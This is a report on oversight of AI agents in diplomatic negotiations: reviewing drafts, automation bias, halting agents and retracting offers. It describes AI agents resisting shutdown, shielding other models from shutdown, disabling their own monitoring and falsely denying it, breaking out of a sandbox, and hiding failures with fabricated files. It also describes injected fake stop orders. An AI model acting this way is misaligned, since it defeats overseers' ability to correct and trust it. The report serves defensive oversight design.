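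Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline doesn't help if an official signed the agreement on the day of the conversation. But the participants were online survey respondents talking to strangers, and an official with a written mandate and sceptical colleagues should be harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not test experienced negotiators as persuaders, and they accept that negotiators might do better than debaters.

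The delegation's own system can have the same effect on its approver. It might send the head of delegation a request to go down to 53% with three pages of fluent reasons that she has no time to check. She could require every request to begin with the figures and give its reasons in about 50 words, the length at which the AI lost its lead. Someone who has not been corresponding with the neighbour should check the factual claims. If a long exchange with the other side leaves her wanting to go below the floor, she should have to ask the minister for a new mandate, because neither she nor the system can change the number in the gate.

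## Reviewing proposals and draft texts

A gate can block a herring share of 51%, but a person has to read forty pages of treaty text to notice that the article on inspections has disappeared. The review formula's 70% catch rate for bad offers is an assumption. A real reviewer's rate depends on what she compares the draft with, how she works and how much else she has read that day.

### What to check in a draft

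Suppose the system has drafted a new herring agreement from last year's text. The reviewer first compares each obligation in the draft with the mandate, including obligations that contain no numbers. The draft might keep the share at 57% but state that the home government "shall ensure" daily catch reports from its boats, when the minister had agreed only to "endeavour" to provide them. She then goes through the mandate to check that the draft includes everything the minister asked for.

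Missing text is harder to spot than wrong text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' reliance on AI, notes that anyone can check a false statement against the record, but nothing on the page reveals an omission, so the reader has to redo part of the work to find it. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026), a plan for testing AI-written contract clauses, describes clauses that read well but leave out an essential exception. In the herring agreement, the missing exception could be the one that lets boats land small amounts of herring caught while fishing for something else.

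Where an earlier text exists, ordinary comparison software will show every deletion. The delegation should run it after each round of edits, because a model may damage passages that nobody asked it to touch. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on real documents, such as an accounting ledger, from 52 fields of work. Each model had to make a complicated edit and then reverse it, ten times over, so a perfect model would have ended with the original document. By the end, the three best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Giving four of the models tools for editing files made the results slightly worse.

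The figure is a poor guide to how much of a herring agreement would survive today, because those models date from spring 2026 or earlier and nobody edits a treaty by making and undoing the same changes. The type of damage is more relevant. Laban and colleagues found a small number of severe errors, which a reader would miss if she looked only at the paragraph she asked the system to change.

The system may also support a clause with a precedent that doesn't exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing every year. Software can help catch them, but it raises many false alarms. GPT-5, one of five models they tested as checkers, caught 84.4% of the errors they had inserted into excerpts from legal briefs. Its F1 score, which combines that rate with the share of warnings that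 were correct, was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Checking is harder still for a treaty office, because many of its precedents are in unpublished records of earlier talks. The reviewer should open the cited agreement and read the article herself, or delete the citation.

Reviewers need to check how defined terms are used throughout the document. If Article 1 defines "fishing vessel" and Article 9 refers to a "vessel", a tribunal may conclude that the parties meant two different things. A program can list every use of each term, and a lawyer can then decide whether a difference is a mistake.

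Differences between language versions can cause worse trouble. In 1889 Italy and Ethiopia signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. The Italian text obliged Ethiopia to conduct its foreign relations through Italy, while the Amharic text only allowed it to. Italy claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia, Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim, and the two countries went to war. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties now presumes that a term has the same meaning in each authentic text. If the texts still conflict, judges look for the meaning that best reconciles them, but neither side may be satisfied with the result.

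A model could make such conflicts more likely if it treats the English version as the original. *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game*, the American Society of International Law's announcement of a January 2026 talk, notes that tools such as ChatGPT were trained mainly on Western, English-language material. Someone fluent in both languages should therefore compare the two authentic versions directly.

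Reviewers have to distinguish accidental ambiguity from ambiguity that made agreement possible. In November 1967 the UN Security Council unanimously called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text omitted "the" before "territories", so governments could disagree about whether it meant all of them. The French version, "des territoires occupés", reads more naturally as all of them. An AI system told to make a draft clearer could easily add "the" and destroy such a compromise.

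Only people who followed the talks know which vague phrases to leave alone. The delegation could list those phrases and have the comparison software flag any change to them. The delegation would have to keep the list secret, because it would show what each side failed to get. As of early December 2026, no public test had surfaced that measured whether AI systems preserve deliberate ambiguity or keep two language versions of a treaty consistent.

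### Tests of AI drafting

In spring 2025, two American professors of international law published the results of asking chatbots to draft two politically difficult treaties. The version of ChatGPT they used had knowledge up to July 2024, so newer models have long since surpassed it.

The first treaty was a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders order a nuclear launch. The professors wanted a text that all five permanent members of the Security Council could sign. ChatGPT's draft prohibited AI from automating the decision to launch and also from being part of any component of the command system. It allowed AI to provide advice and analysis, and to help with early warning if the early-warning system stayed separate from command. For verification, it proposed a UN mechanism, annual reports and inspections. The professors found that the text contained almost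 everything they would have expected in a first draft. ChatGPT wrote it in about fifteen seconds, and they thought they would have needed at least several days. Microsoft's Copilot produced a similar but less detailed text.

ChatGPT's draft would still have needed work from a government lawyer. Under its wording, an AI adviser that a president consults before a launch could count as either permitted advice or a forbidden component of the command system. When the professors gave ChatGPT the draft a few days later, it suggested defining "direct human control" more clearly and distinguishing more sharply between defence systems and nuclear command.

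The second text was an extradition treaty between the United States and China, which do not have one. Most of it followed standard American treaties, but two grounds for refusing extradition were unusual. One concerned capital punishment. The other applied when a state had substantial grounds to believe that the request aimed to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, gender or political opinion. The professors thought both were sensible, given American concerns about Chinese courts. They noted that the US–Ireland treaty and a UN model treaty contain wording similar to the second.

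The capital punishment clause shows why a reviewer should begin with the mandate. Extradition treaties normally apply in both directions, and the United States also executes people, so China could use the clause to refuse American requests. The US government might accept that, but a minister should decide, and a reviewer who judged only the quality of the drafting would not know that a decision was needed.

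ChatGPT gave plausible reasons for the persecution clause when the professors asked, but it was much less reliable when they asked for sources on other legal questions. When they asked for evidence that various states in Africa, Asia and Latin America accepted a rule on state responsibility, it cited a single report about violence against lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those states' views. It also wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's 200-mile territorial sea, but when questioned, it replied that it had no evidence of this.

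These tests show that even a 2024 model could produce a usable first draft. They don't show how such drafts compare with a treaty office's, because the professors judged the texts themselves and had no human draft to compare them with. The chatbots also had no confidential mandate and no opposing delegation.

LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that human lawyers wrote reliable first drafts in 56.7% of 30 contract tasks. The best lawyer reached 70%, and the best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, a difference of one task. In a later test by the AI data company micro1, models marked up software contracts over several rounds of negotiation. GPT-5.5 scored highest, but all the models were weak at deciding which issues mattered most, a skill a delegation needs when it has one night to read a draft.

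Unfamiliar subjects appear to be harder for AI systems. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), one language model played several characters who debated a constitution for a community of AI agents. Most of their proposals combined familiar constitutional ideas with AI vocabulary, and the characters did not work through what the new situation would change. AI advice on conflicts is also still poor. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) retested six models on three real situations, and none reached the 50-point pass mark. A ministry can reasonably expect a good first draft of a herring agreement, which consists mostly of standard clauses, but it would need to read a draft treaty on a new technology much more sceptically.

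### Automation bias

Even experts may accept a wrong suggestion when they would have judged correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

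Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of those cases wrong. The AI product was fictional, and a real hospital might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases. A treaty lawyer also has more time and can consult colleagues. But the lawyer would come to trust the herring system in the same way, by seeing weeks of good drafts before the first bad one.

An older experiment suggests that knowing a little about AI may not protect people from trusting it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members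 of the public, and the study predates the routine use of chatbots in ministries. Ministries still have reason to test whether a short introductory course makes their reviewers more careful or just more trusting of AI.

Human review without AI is also imperfect. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without a defence from the debtor. In 4% of the cases, major defects should have prevented the judgment, and 32% contained errors that should have been corrected before judgment.

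fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, from a newsletter on American diplomacy, cites a 2024 analysis of many experiments in which human–AI pairs, on average, beat the average human but did worse than the better of the two alone. The pairs did well at creating content and badly at making decisions. Approving or rejecting a draft is a decision, and a reviewer can also make a good proposal worse, as some players did in the chip game when they shrank the adviser's trades.

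### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents gradually destroys the abilities that oversight requires. This is a stronger claim than saying that people trust machines too much.

An AI agent produces more plans, messages and text than a person can follow, and it keeps asking for approval, so the person stops reading closely. Because the agent does the underlying work, the person also gets less practice at it and knows less about the situation when something goes wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a human. Developers may then train the system on the approvals it receives. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries, the system learns to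 write more of them, and these are even easier to approve without reading.

The best evidence for declining skill comes from medicine. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of doctors who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before their clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The researchers only observed the clinics, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published research, found that few studies raised the issue of skill loss and none had systematically followed it forward in time.

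Other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues mention an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. That may mean they put less effort into writing, but it doesn't show that they became worse at finding errors. A study of nearly 700 people found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but a correlation can't establish whether the AI use or the lower scores came first.

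Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers. Some treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct once it had passed automated tests. A treaty lawyer could take a similarly worrying shortcut by relying on an agent's summary of its changes. However, the developers also set limits in advance and planned work jointly with their agents, so they did more than approve the agents' output. Interviews can't measure whether anyone's skill had declined.

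Reviewing AI drafts could therefore plausibly make treaty lawyers worse at reviewing, but this has not been proven. There is much stronger evidence that people accept wrong suggestions straight away, and that alone justifies most of the precautions that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

They answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. This reply is persuasive for an agent that exchanges offers, but less so for drafting, where the reviewer receives a document and can read it at her own pace.

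Another view is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help, but they warn that explanations can be wrong, take attention to read and make people trust the system too much. The Los Angeles project gives this view some support. Its researchers built an assistant that compared each case with a fixed list of legal requirements and cited the evidence. In a controlled study, 66 law students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant. The study didn't test months of use, so it doesn't show how the assistant affects fatigue or skill over time.

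The third objection is that better-aligned systems, which reliably do what people intend, will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such systems don't exist yet, and that training on human preferences can reward fluent, agreeable answers over careful ones. They also cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating a file or replacing a source they could not reach.

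An agent that could not open an annex on fishing zones might deliver a tidy draft without reporting the problem. The reviewer should get the computer's log of the files the agent opened as well as the agent's report. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a test that a ministry could run beforehand, in which it asks the agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checks whether the agent admits that it can't.

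### Making review more reliable

The easiest remedy is for the head of delegation to write down her own position before she opens the draft. One page is enough to list what the agreement must contain, what it must not contain and which points are open. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. She can also use the page to check the draft for omissions.

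Experiments with AI critics show how much such a list matters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) added, altered or removed a fact in copies of accurate medical notes, then tested whether AI critics would score the flawed copy below the original. Across eight designs, the critics did so in 79 to 94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one had been removed, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not help much.

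The AI got better at detecting omissions when it first listed the facts from the doctor's conversation with the patient and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2%. People may do no better without a list. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI drafts.

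Review can also begin before there is a draft. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the work was divided and how closely the person was involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but those strategies helped people less in correcting a problematic action once it was visible. Web tasks are very different from treaties, but an official can approve an outline of twelve articles in ten minutes, and a missing article is much easier to notice in an outline than in a forty-page draft.

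The draft should show every change from the last agreed text, with a reason and an exact source beside each. The comparison software should mark the changes, because a model's own account of them may be incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues note that people take the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so a source protects the delegation only if somebody opens it.

A second reader adds to the cost of review and helps only if he reads independently. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which neither the lawyer who filed the citations nor the trial judge caught that the cited cases did not exist. The judge relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside. He may have assumed that the lawyer had checked them. In a delegation, the second reader should finish before he sees the first reader's comments, and he should have different knowledge. A treaty lawyer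 is therefore better paired with a fisheries official than with another treaty lawyer. Neither reader's promotion should depend on closing the deal.

Before people review a draft, a different AI model can critique it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71. Running the same model three times caught no more errors, but pooling the general-purpose models raised the total to 93 when two commercial review tools were included, and to 91 without them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the extra catches may have come with many useless warnings. If a ministry uses a critic from another company, that company may also see the draft, unless the ministry runs the model on its own computers.

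The critic's instructions also matter. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review financial briefs that contained occasional errors, and told it how common errors were and what checking would cost. In almost every review, the model checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where the expected benefit of checking began to exceed the cost. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A delegation should therefore tell its critic to check every clause, and use the log to confirm that it did.

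Rotation and workload limits protect the reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and regular periods of work without AI. Full rotation doesn't suit treaty talks well because a newcomer doesn't know why the delegation chose each word. The lawyers could instead exchange chapters, and each could draft one article per round without AI. This would also address the worry in fp21's article that the State Department might shed the experienced officials best able to check what AI writes.

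No study has established how many pages of treaty text a person can safely review in a day. Heads of legal services can watch for warning signs, such as reviewers who spend less time per page while approving as much as before. They should use these numbers only to adjust workloads, because such monitoring can easily become a way to rank staff, and reviewers would then leave documents open to look diligent.

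If a ministry can adopt only two of these measures, it should choose the position written in advance and the software comparison. Both help catch omissions, which AI critics are worst at finding. The next priority should be a second human reader for any text that someone will initial or sign.

### Measuring review with planted errors

A ministry can test its reviewers by planting errors in a text and counting how many they catch. Someone outside the review team takes an old agreement, writes a mandate that matches it, and then makes 40 changes to the agreement. Some should alter a number or verb, and others should delete a clause, cite a false precedent or make two language versions disagree. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to spot that the models caught nearly all of them, and he had to delete text to make the test hard enough.

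Suppose a reviewer catches 28 of the 40 errors, or 70%. With so few errors, chance strongly affects the result. The 95% interval runs from about 55 to 82%, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. If the reviewer caught 70 of 100 errors, the interval would narrow to about 60 to 78%. The ministry can use the lower end in the review formula. For the herring offers, 55% would still be enough, since review is worthwhile there even if the reader catches only a third of the errors.

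A second reader who also catches 70% seems to solve most of the problem. If the two readers' misses are independent, both miss an error 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and together they catch 91%. But people with similar training tend to miss the same things, as in this invented result:

| Type of error | Planted | First reader caught | Second reader caught | At least one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
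| Changed number or verb | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Missing clause or exception | 12 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| False precedent | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Inconsistent term or translation | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 28 | 34 |

Together the two readers caught 85% of the errors. In a test this small, chance could explain the gap between 85% and 91%. But all six errors that both readers missed were omitted clauses, so this ministry needs a better checklist more than a third reader. Litvak's results show the same effect on a larger scale. Together his 11 systems missed seven of the 100 errors, but they would almost certainly have caught them all if they had missed errors independently at the rates he measured.

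The total can also hide a serious error. A reader who catches 39 of 40 errors but misses a change in the herring share from 57% to 47% has failed at the main task. Narayanan and Singh score a clause by its most severe defect instead of averaging across qualities. A ministry could similarly report the most harmful missed error alongside the percentage. It should also include some clean passages in the test and count how often reviewers "correct" them, which gives the rate of wrongly blocked offers used in the formula.

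Reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably read more carefully than usual, so the test may overstate how well they normally review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors during normal work, and airports already do this by showing security staff false images of weapons in X-rayed bags. In a treaty office, a planted error that nobody caught could reach the other government, so the office should use a separate copy of the draft, and the person who planted the errors should confirm that none of them entered the real one.

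Two independent readers can also help a delegation estimate how many errors remain in a real draft. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reader found 8 of the first reader's 12, or two-thirds, so the second reader probably found about two-thirds of all the errors, which suggests a total of 15. Together they found 14, so about one remains. If both readers tend to miss the same kinds of errors, this estimate will be too low.

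## Stopping the system and taking back an offer

Even two careful readers miss some errors, and a delegation may discover one only after the system has acted on it. Suppose the cod delegation's agent emails the neighbouring government an offer of 12,000 tonnes at 14:10, and an official sees it at 14:20. She has to stop the software before it sends anything else, which should take seconds or minutes. She then has to undo the offer's effect on the neighbour, which may take weeks and may not fully succeed. This is harder if the shutdown also destroys the record of what the agent offered.

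### Halting the software

The official should start with the quickest step, because it limits the damage while she does the rest:

1. Pause new messages. She blocks the agent's outgoing mail at the ministry's server, so that anything the agent writes waits in a queue.
2. Revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use the mail account, the document store and any outside service. Technicians also need to end sessions that are already open, since a new password does not always close them.
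3. Stop the sub-agents. The agent may have started helpers, such as one that edits annexes and one that follows the neighbour's press, as well as tasks timed to run overnight. The ministry needs its own list of these, because the agent's list may be wrong.
4. Preserve the logs. Before anyone restarts or deletes anything, a technician copies the prompts, drafts and sent messages to storage that the agent cannot alter.
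5. Hand over to a human who already knows the talks. A one-page note, which a person updates every evening, lists the last offer from each side, any promises about to fall due and whom to telephone.

The handover matters because stopping can itself cause harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives the example of process plants, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that operators wanted to prevent. If an agent is arranging a prisoner exchange and has told one side to expect a bus at noon, halting it at 11:50 could leave people waiting at a crossing with nobody to explain why. The official who takes over has to complete or cancel such arrangements by hand.

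A stop also needs somebody willing to order it. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. His shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reports of harm from AI, and no stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. A delegation should let any member pause outgoing messages without asking permission, since a needless pause usually does little harm, but only the head of the delegation should be able to restart them.

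None of the five steps requires the model's cooperation. A language model only produces text. When it "sends" an email, it writes a request that an ordinary program with access to the account carries out. As Perez points out, revoking a credential or cutting a connection stops that program whatever the model writes. This works only if the agent has no administrator rights, which it could use to restore its own access.

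### The off-switch game

An AI system can resist a stop order even without a survival instinct, because it cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off. Staying on helps with almost any goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when such a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0.

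Suppose the action is sending an offer that is worth +10 to the government with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Sending it without asking is worth, on average:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

A perfect human would allow a good offer and block a bad one, so deferring to her is worth:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

If she makes the wrong choice at rate e, she blocks some good offers and lets some bad ones through. Deferring is then worth:

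0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

That is more than 4 only if e is below one third. The reviewer assumed for the herring offers wrongly blocks 10% of good offers and misses 30% of bad ones. She is accurate enough, because deferring to her is worth 6.

The more confident the agent is, the more reliable the human must be for the agent to have reason to defer to her. If the agent puts the chance that an offer is good at 95%, deferring is better only if she errs less than about 9.5% of the time. If it is certain that the offer is good, any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that bypassing the human is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that was overconfident about the mandate would have the same reason to bypass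 a foreign minister.

A single error rate is a simplification. The paper also models a human who errs less often when more is at stake. That assumption is reasonable for an absurd figure but not for a deleted clause, which can do serious harm and still go unnoticed.

The other assumptions are harder for a ministry to check. The agent must aim at the government's good rather than at closing a deal, and it must treat a stop order as evidence that its offer was bad. Waiting must have no downside, and the game must have only one round. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that with a fallible human, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what that person wants. No language model is guaranteed to have that uncertainty.

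Penalizing disobedience does not solve the problem either. Perez cites a proof that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that ignoring a stop order is never permissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task.

### Do models accept a stop order?

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) describes a laboratory test by Palisade Research in which models worked on tasks that a shutdown mechanism could cut short. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even though the prompt explicitly told them not to. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions.

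Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind traced earlier findings of this kind largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the original goal. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a replication with OpenAI's o4-mini in which the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear which instruction took precedence. This was a single test of one older model, and the author does not claim that resistance can never return. A reader's comment on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggests instead that models trained on automatically graded tasks keep working as if they were still being graded. Under either explanation, the models were trying to finish their task, so the same problem could arise with a delegation's agent, which always has a task to finish.

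In a Berkeley study described in the same Fortune article, models acted to keep other models from being shut down. The prompt is a less likely explanation here, because Dawn Song, who led the research, says it did not mention protecting other models. A ministry should therefore not rely on one agent to halt another.

Newer models do much better when they can check who is giving the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and asked seven models to respond. Each model could verify a digital signature that showed whether the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models together failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, failed in 11.7% of cases on one set. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed in at most 0.3% on all three.

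Without the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7 to 47.5%. In 77% of failures without the check, the model continued the task instead of stopping or refusing, so an alarm triggered by refusals would have missed most of them.

Some of this is sensible caution, because an unsigned order may be a trick. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop orders in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and GPT-5.6-Sol obeyed 12, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. In general, the models that most readily obeyed real stop orders were also the easiest to fool. A neighbouring government could put a fake order in an annex and halt the delegation's agent an hour before a deadline. Perez describes a real case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges because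 a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. Stop orders should therefore reach the system through a channel that outsiders cannot write to.

Models sometimes failed to stop even when the order had a valid signature. In recordings of real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the order was genuine. Models often cited unfinished work. After a warning that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In these signed tests, telling the model that its task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures on all three sets, so that wording may work better than a plain "stop now".

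The tests covered only programming, and an agent that talked its overseer out of giving the order to stop would have counted as fully compliant. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. A 1% failure rate is tolerable for a request to stop, but too high for an emergency stop.

Pausing a system to correct it can also make its work worse. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that models that did well undisturbed could do worse when researchers cut their time short or changed the facts midway. After a pause, a delegation should restart the system from a clean brief instead of giving it one new figure and telling it to continue.

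Agents can also interfere with the systems that would reveal a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring during internal coding work. They had interpreted routine instructions as permission, and one then falsely denied removing a monitor, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. An agent tidying a delegation's mail rules could plausibly delete the one that copies every message to the legal adviser, so this rule should be kept on a server the agent cannot change.

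### Taking back what has gone out

Some email services hold each message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. A ministry can similarly hold the agent's messages on its own server for an hour. The official who noticed the 12,000 tonnes at 14:20 would then only have to delete the message.

Delayed sending helps only if someone happens to check the offer before it goes out. A veto window also sends the offer to a particular person for review, but if she answers within 30 minutes nine times out of ten, a 30-minute window will let one offer in ten go out before she answers. The ministry should make the window long enough for days when she is slow to respond, and start it only after she has confirmed that she is on duty.

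Once an offer has gone out, an expiry time limits how long a mistake can last. If the offer lapses at 18:00 on Thursday, nobody has to remember to withdraw it. For contracts under the UN convention on international sales of goods, a fixed time for acceptance can indicate that the offer is irrevocable until then, so the text should say that the ministry may withdraw it at any time before acceptance. Very short deadlines put pressure on the other side, which may resent them.

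If a government says in advance that every text is ad referendum, withdrawing one is less of a breach of trust, because the neighbour knew from the start that the government might say no. The drawback is that the neighbour will hold something back too, since few negotiators will give up their best concession in return for one that the other side may withdraw.

If the neighbour has already received a mistaken offer, the head of delegation should telephone at once, before the neighbour accepts it or reports it to its ministers. She should then send a written correction and ask for an acknowledgement. Lawyers can prepare the correction before the talks begin: "We sent our message of 14:10 today in error, and it does not stand. Our position remains the 8,000 tonnes in Monday's letter."

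Using the same neutral sentence each time the delegation withdraws a mistaken figure avoids revealing whether that figure was within its mandate. Adding that 12,000 tonnes was never available would be true and might help in this case. But the next mistaken figure may fall within the mandate. The delegation could not truthfully deny that one was available, and its silence would reveal that it was.

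The neighbour will still draw conclusions from the withdrawn offer. Suppose it had thought the secret ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 6,000 to 14,000 tonnes, an average of 10,000. If it takes the offer as proof that the ceiling is at least 12,000, its average estimate rises to 13,000. If it thinks there is an even chance that the offer was a meaningless fault, its estimate rises to 11,500. The true ceiling is 10,000, so the neighbour may now hold out for fish that the delegation cannot give, and the talks may fail. A mistaken offer of 9,500 tonnes would do a different kind of harm, by correctly revealing that the ceiling is at least that high.

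Blaming the software will not work for long, even when the explanation is true. If a government withdrew three offers in one season because of software faults, the neighbour would probably ignore the fourth until a minister confirmed it. The neighbour might also suspect the government of making offers to test its reaction and then calling them faults. When the error is small, the delegation may do better to accept the loss. If the agent offers 8,300 tonnes when the head of delegation had approved 8,000, she can let the offer stand and ask for something in return.

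### When people are too slow

These measures assume that a person can act before the harm spreads, which may not be true when AI agents deal with each other. In an essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva warn that interacting agents can develop behaviour that none of them shows alone, and that this may be much harder to contain across several systems than in one. They cite the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

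If a delegation's agent sent an offer every four seconds and an official took five minutes to halt it, 75 more offers would go out. The objection therefore holds for machine-speed bargaining, but a ministry can choose a slower pace. With a limit of one message an hour, the same delay lets through at most one offer. Holding each offer before it is sent can reduce that to none, provided the hold is longer than the time needed to notice a mistake and then stop the system.

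Noticing a problem, or acting on a warning about it, can take far longer than stopping the system. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them took part. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. In a negotiation, too, the other side may be the first to see that an agent has gone wrong, so each government should give the other a phone number that a human answers.

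When exchanges have to be fast, an automatic limit should stop them. SIPRI describes "circuit breakers" that call in a human once activity crosses a threshold. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic rule paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Two governments that use software to adjust cod quotas could freeze both systems after ten exchanges without agreement, and delay the effect of any acceptance until the next morning. They would also need to test their agents together beforehand. When SIPRI's essay appeared, no framework required developers to run such joint tests.

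A breaker can also react to a trend before any single offer breaks a rule. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. In the cod talks, three concessions in a row with nothing in return could trigger the breaker.

Delay is most harmful in a crisis. If a ceasefire depends on a reply within minutes, holding messages for an hour could lead to deaths. In that case, a human should write and send the replies, and the AI system should at most advise.

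### Halt drills

A ministry can practise the halt procedure with a dummy mailbox in place of the neighbour's. It should record how long the system kept acting after the order, how many messages went out in that time, and how long the human who took over needed before she could state every open offer correctly. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Drill | Time to stop | Messages sent after the order | Time to brief a human |
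|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning, announced | 40 seconds | 0 | 12 minutes |
| Friday evening, unannounced | 9 minutes | 3 | 55 minutes |
| Wednesday, unannounced, two sub-agents running | 26 minutes | 7 | 35 minutes |

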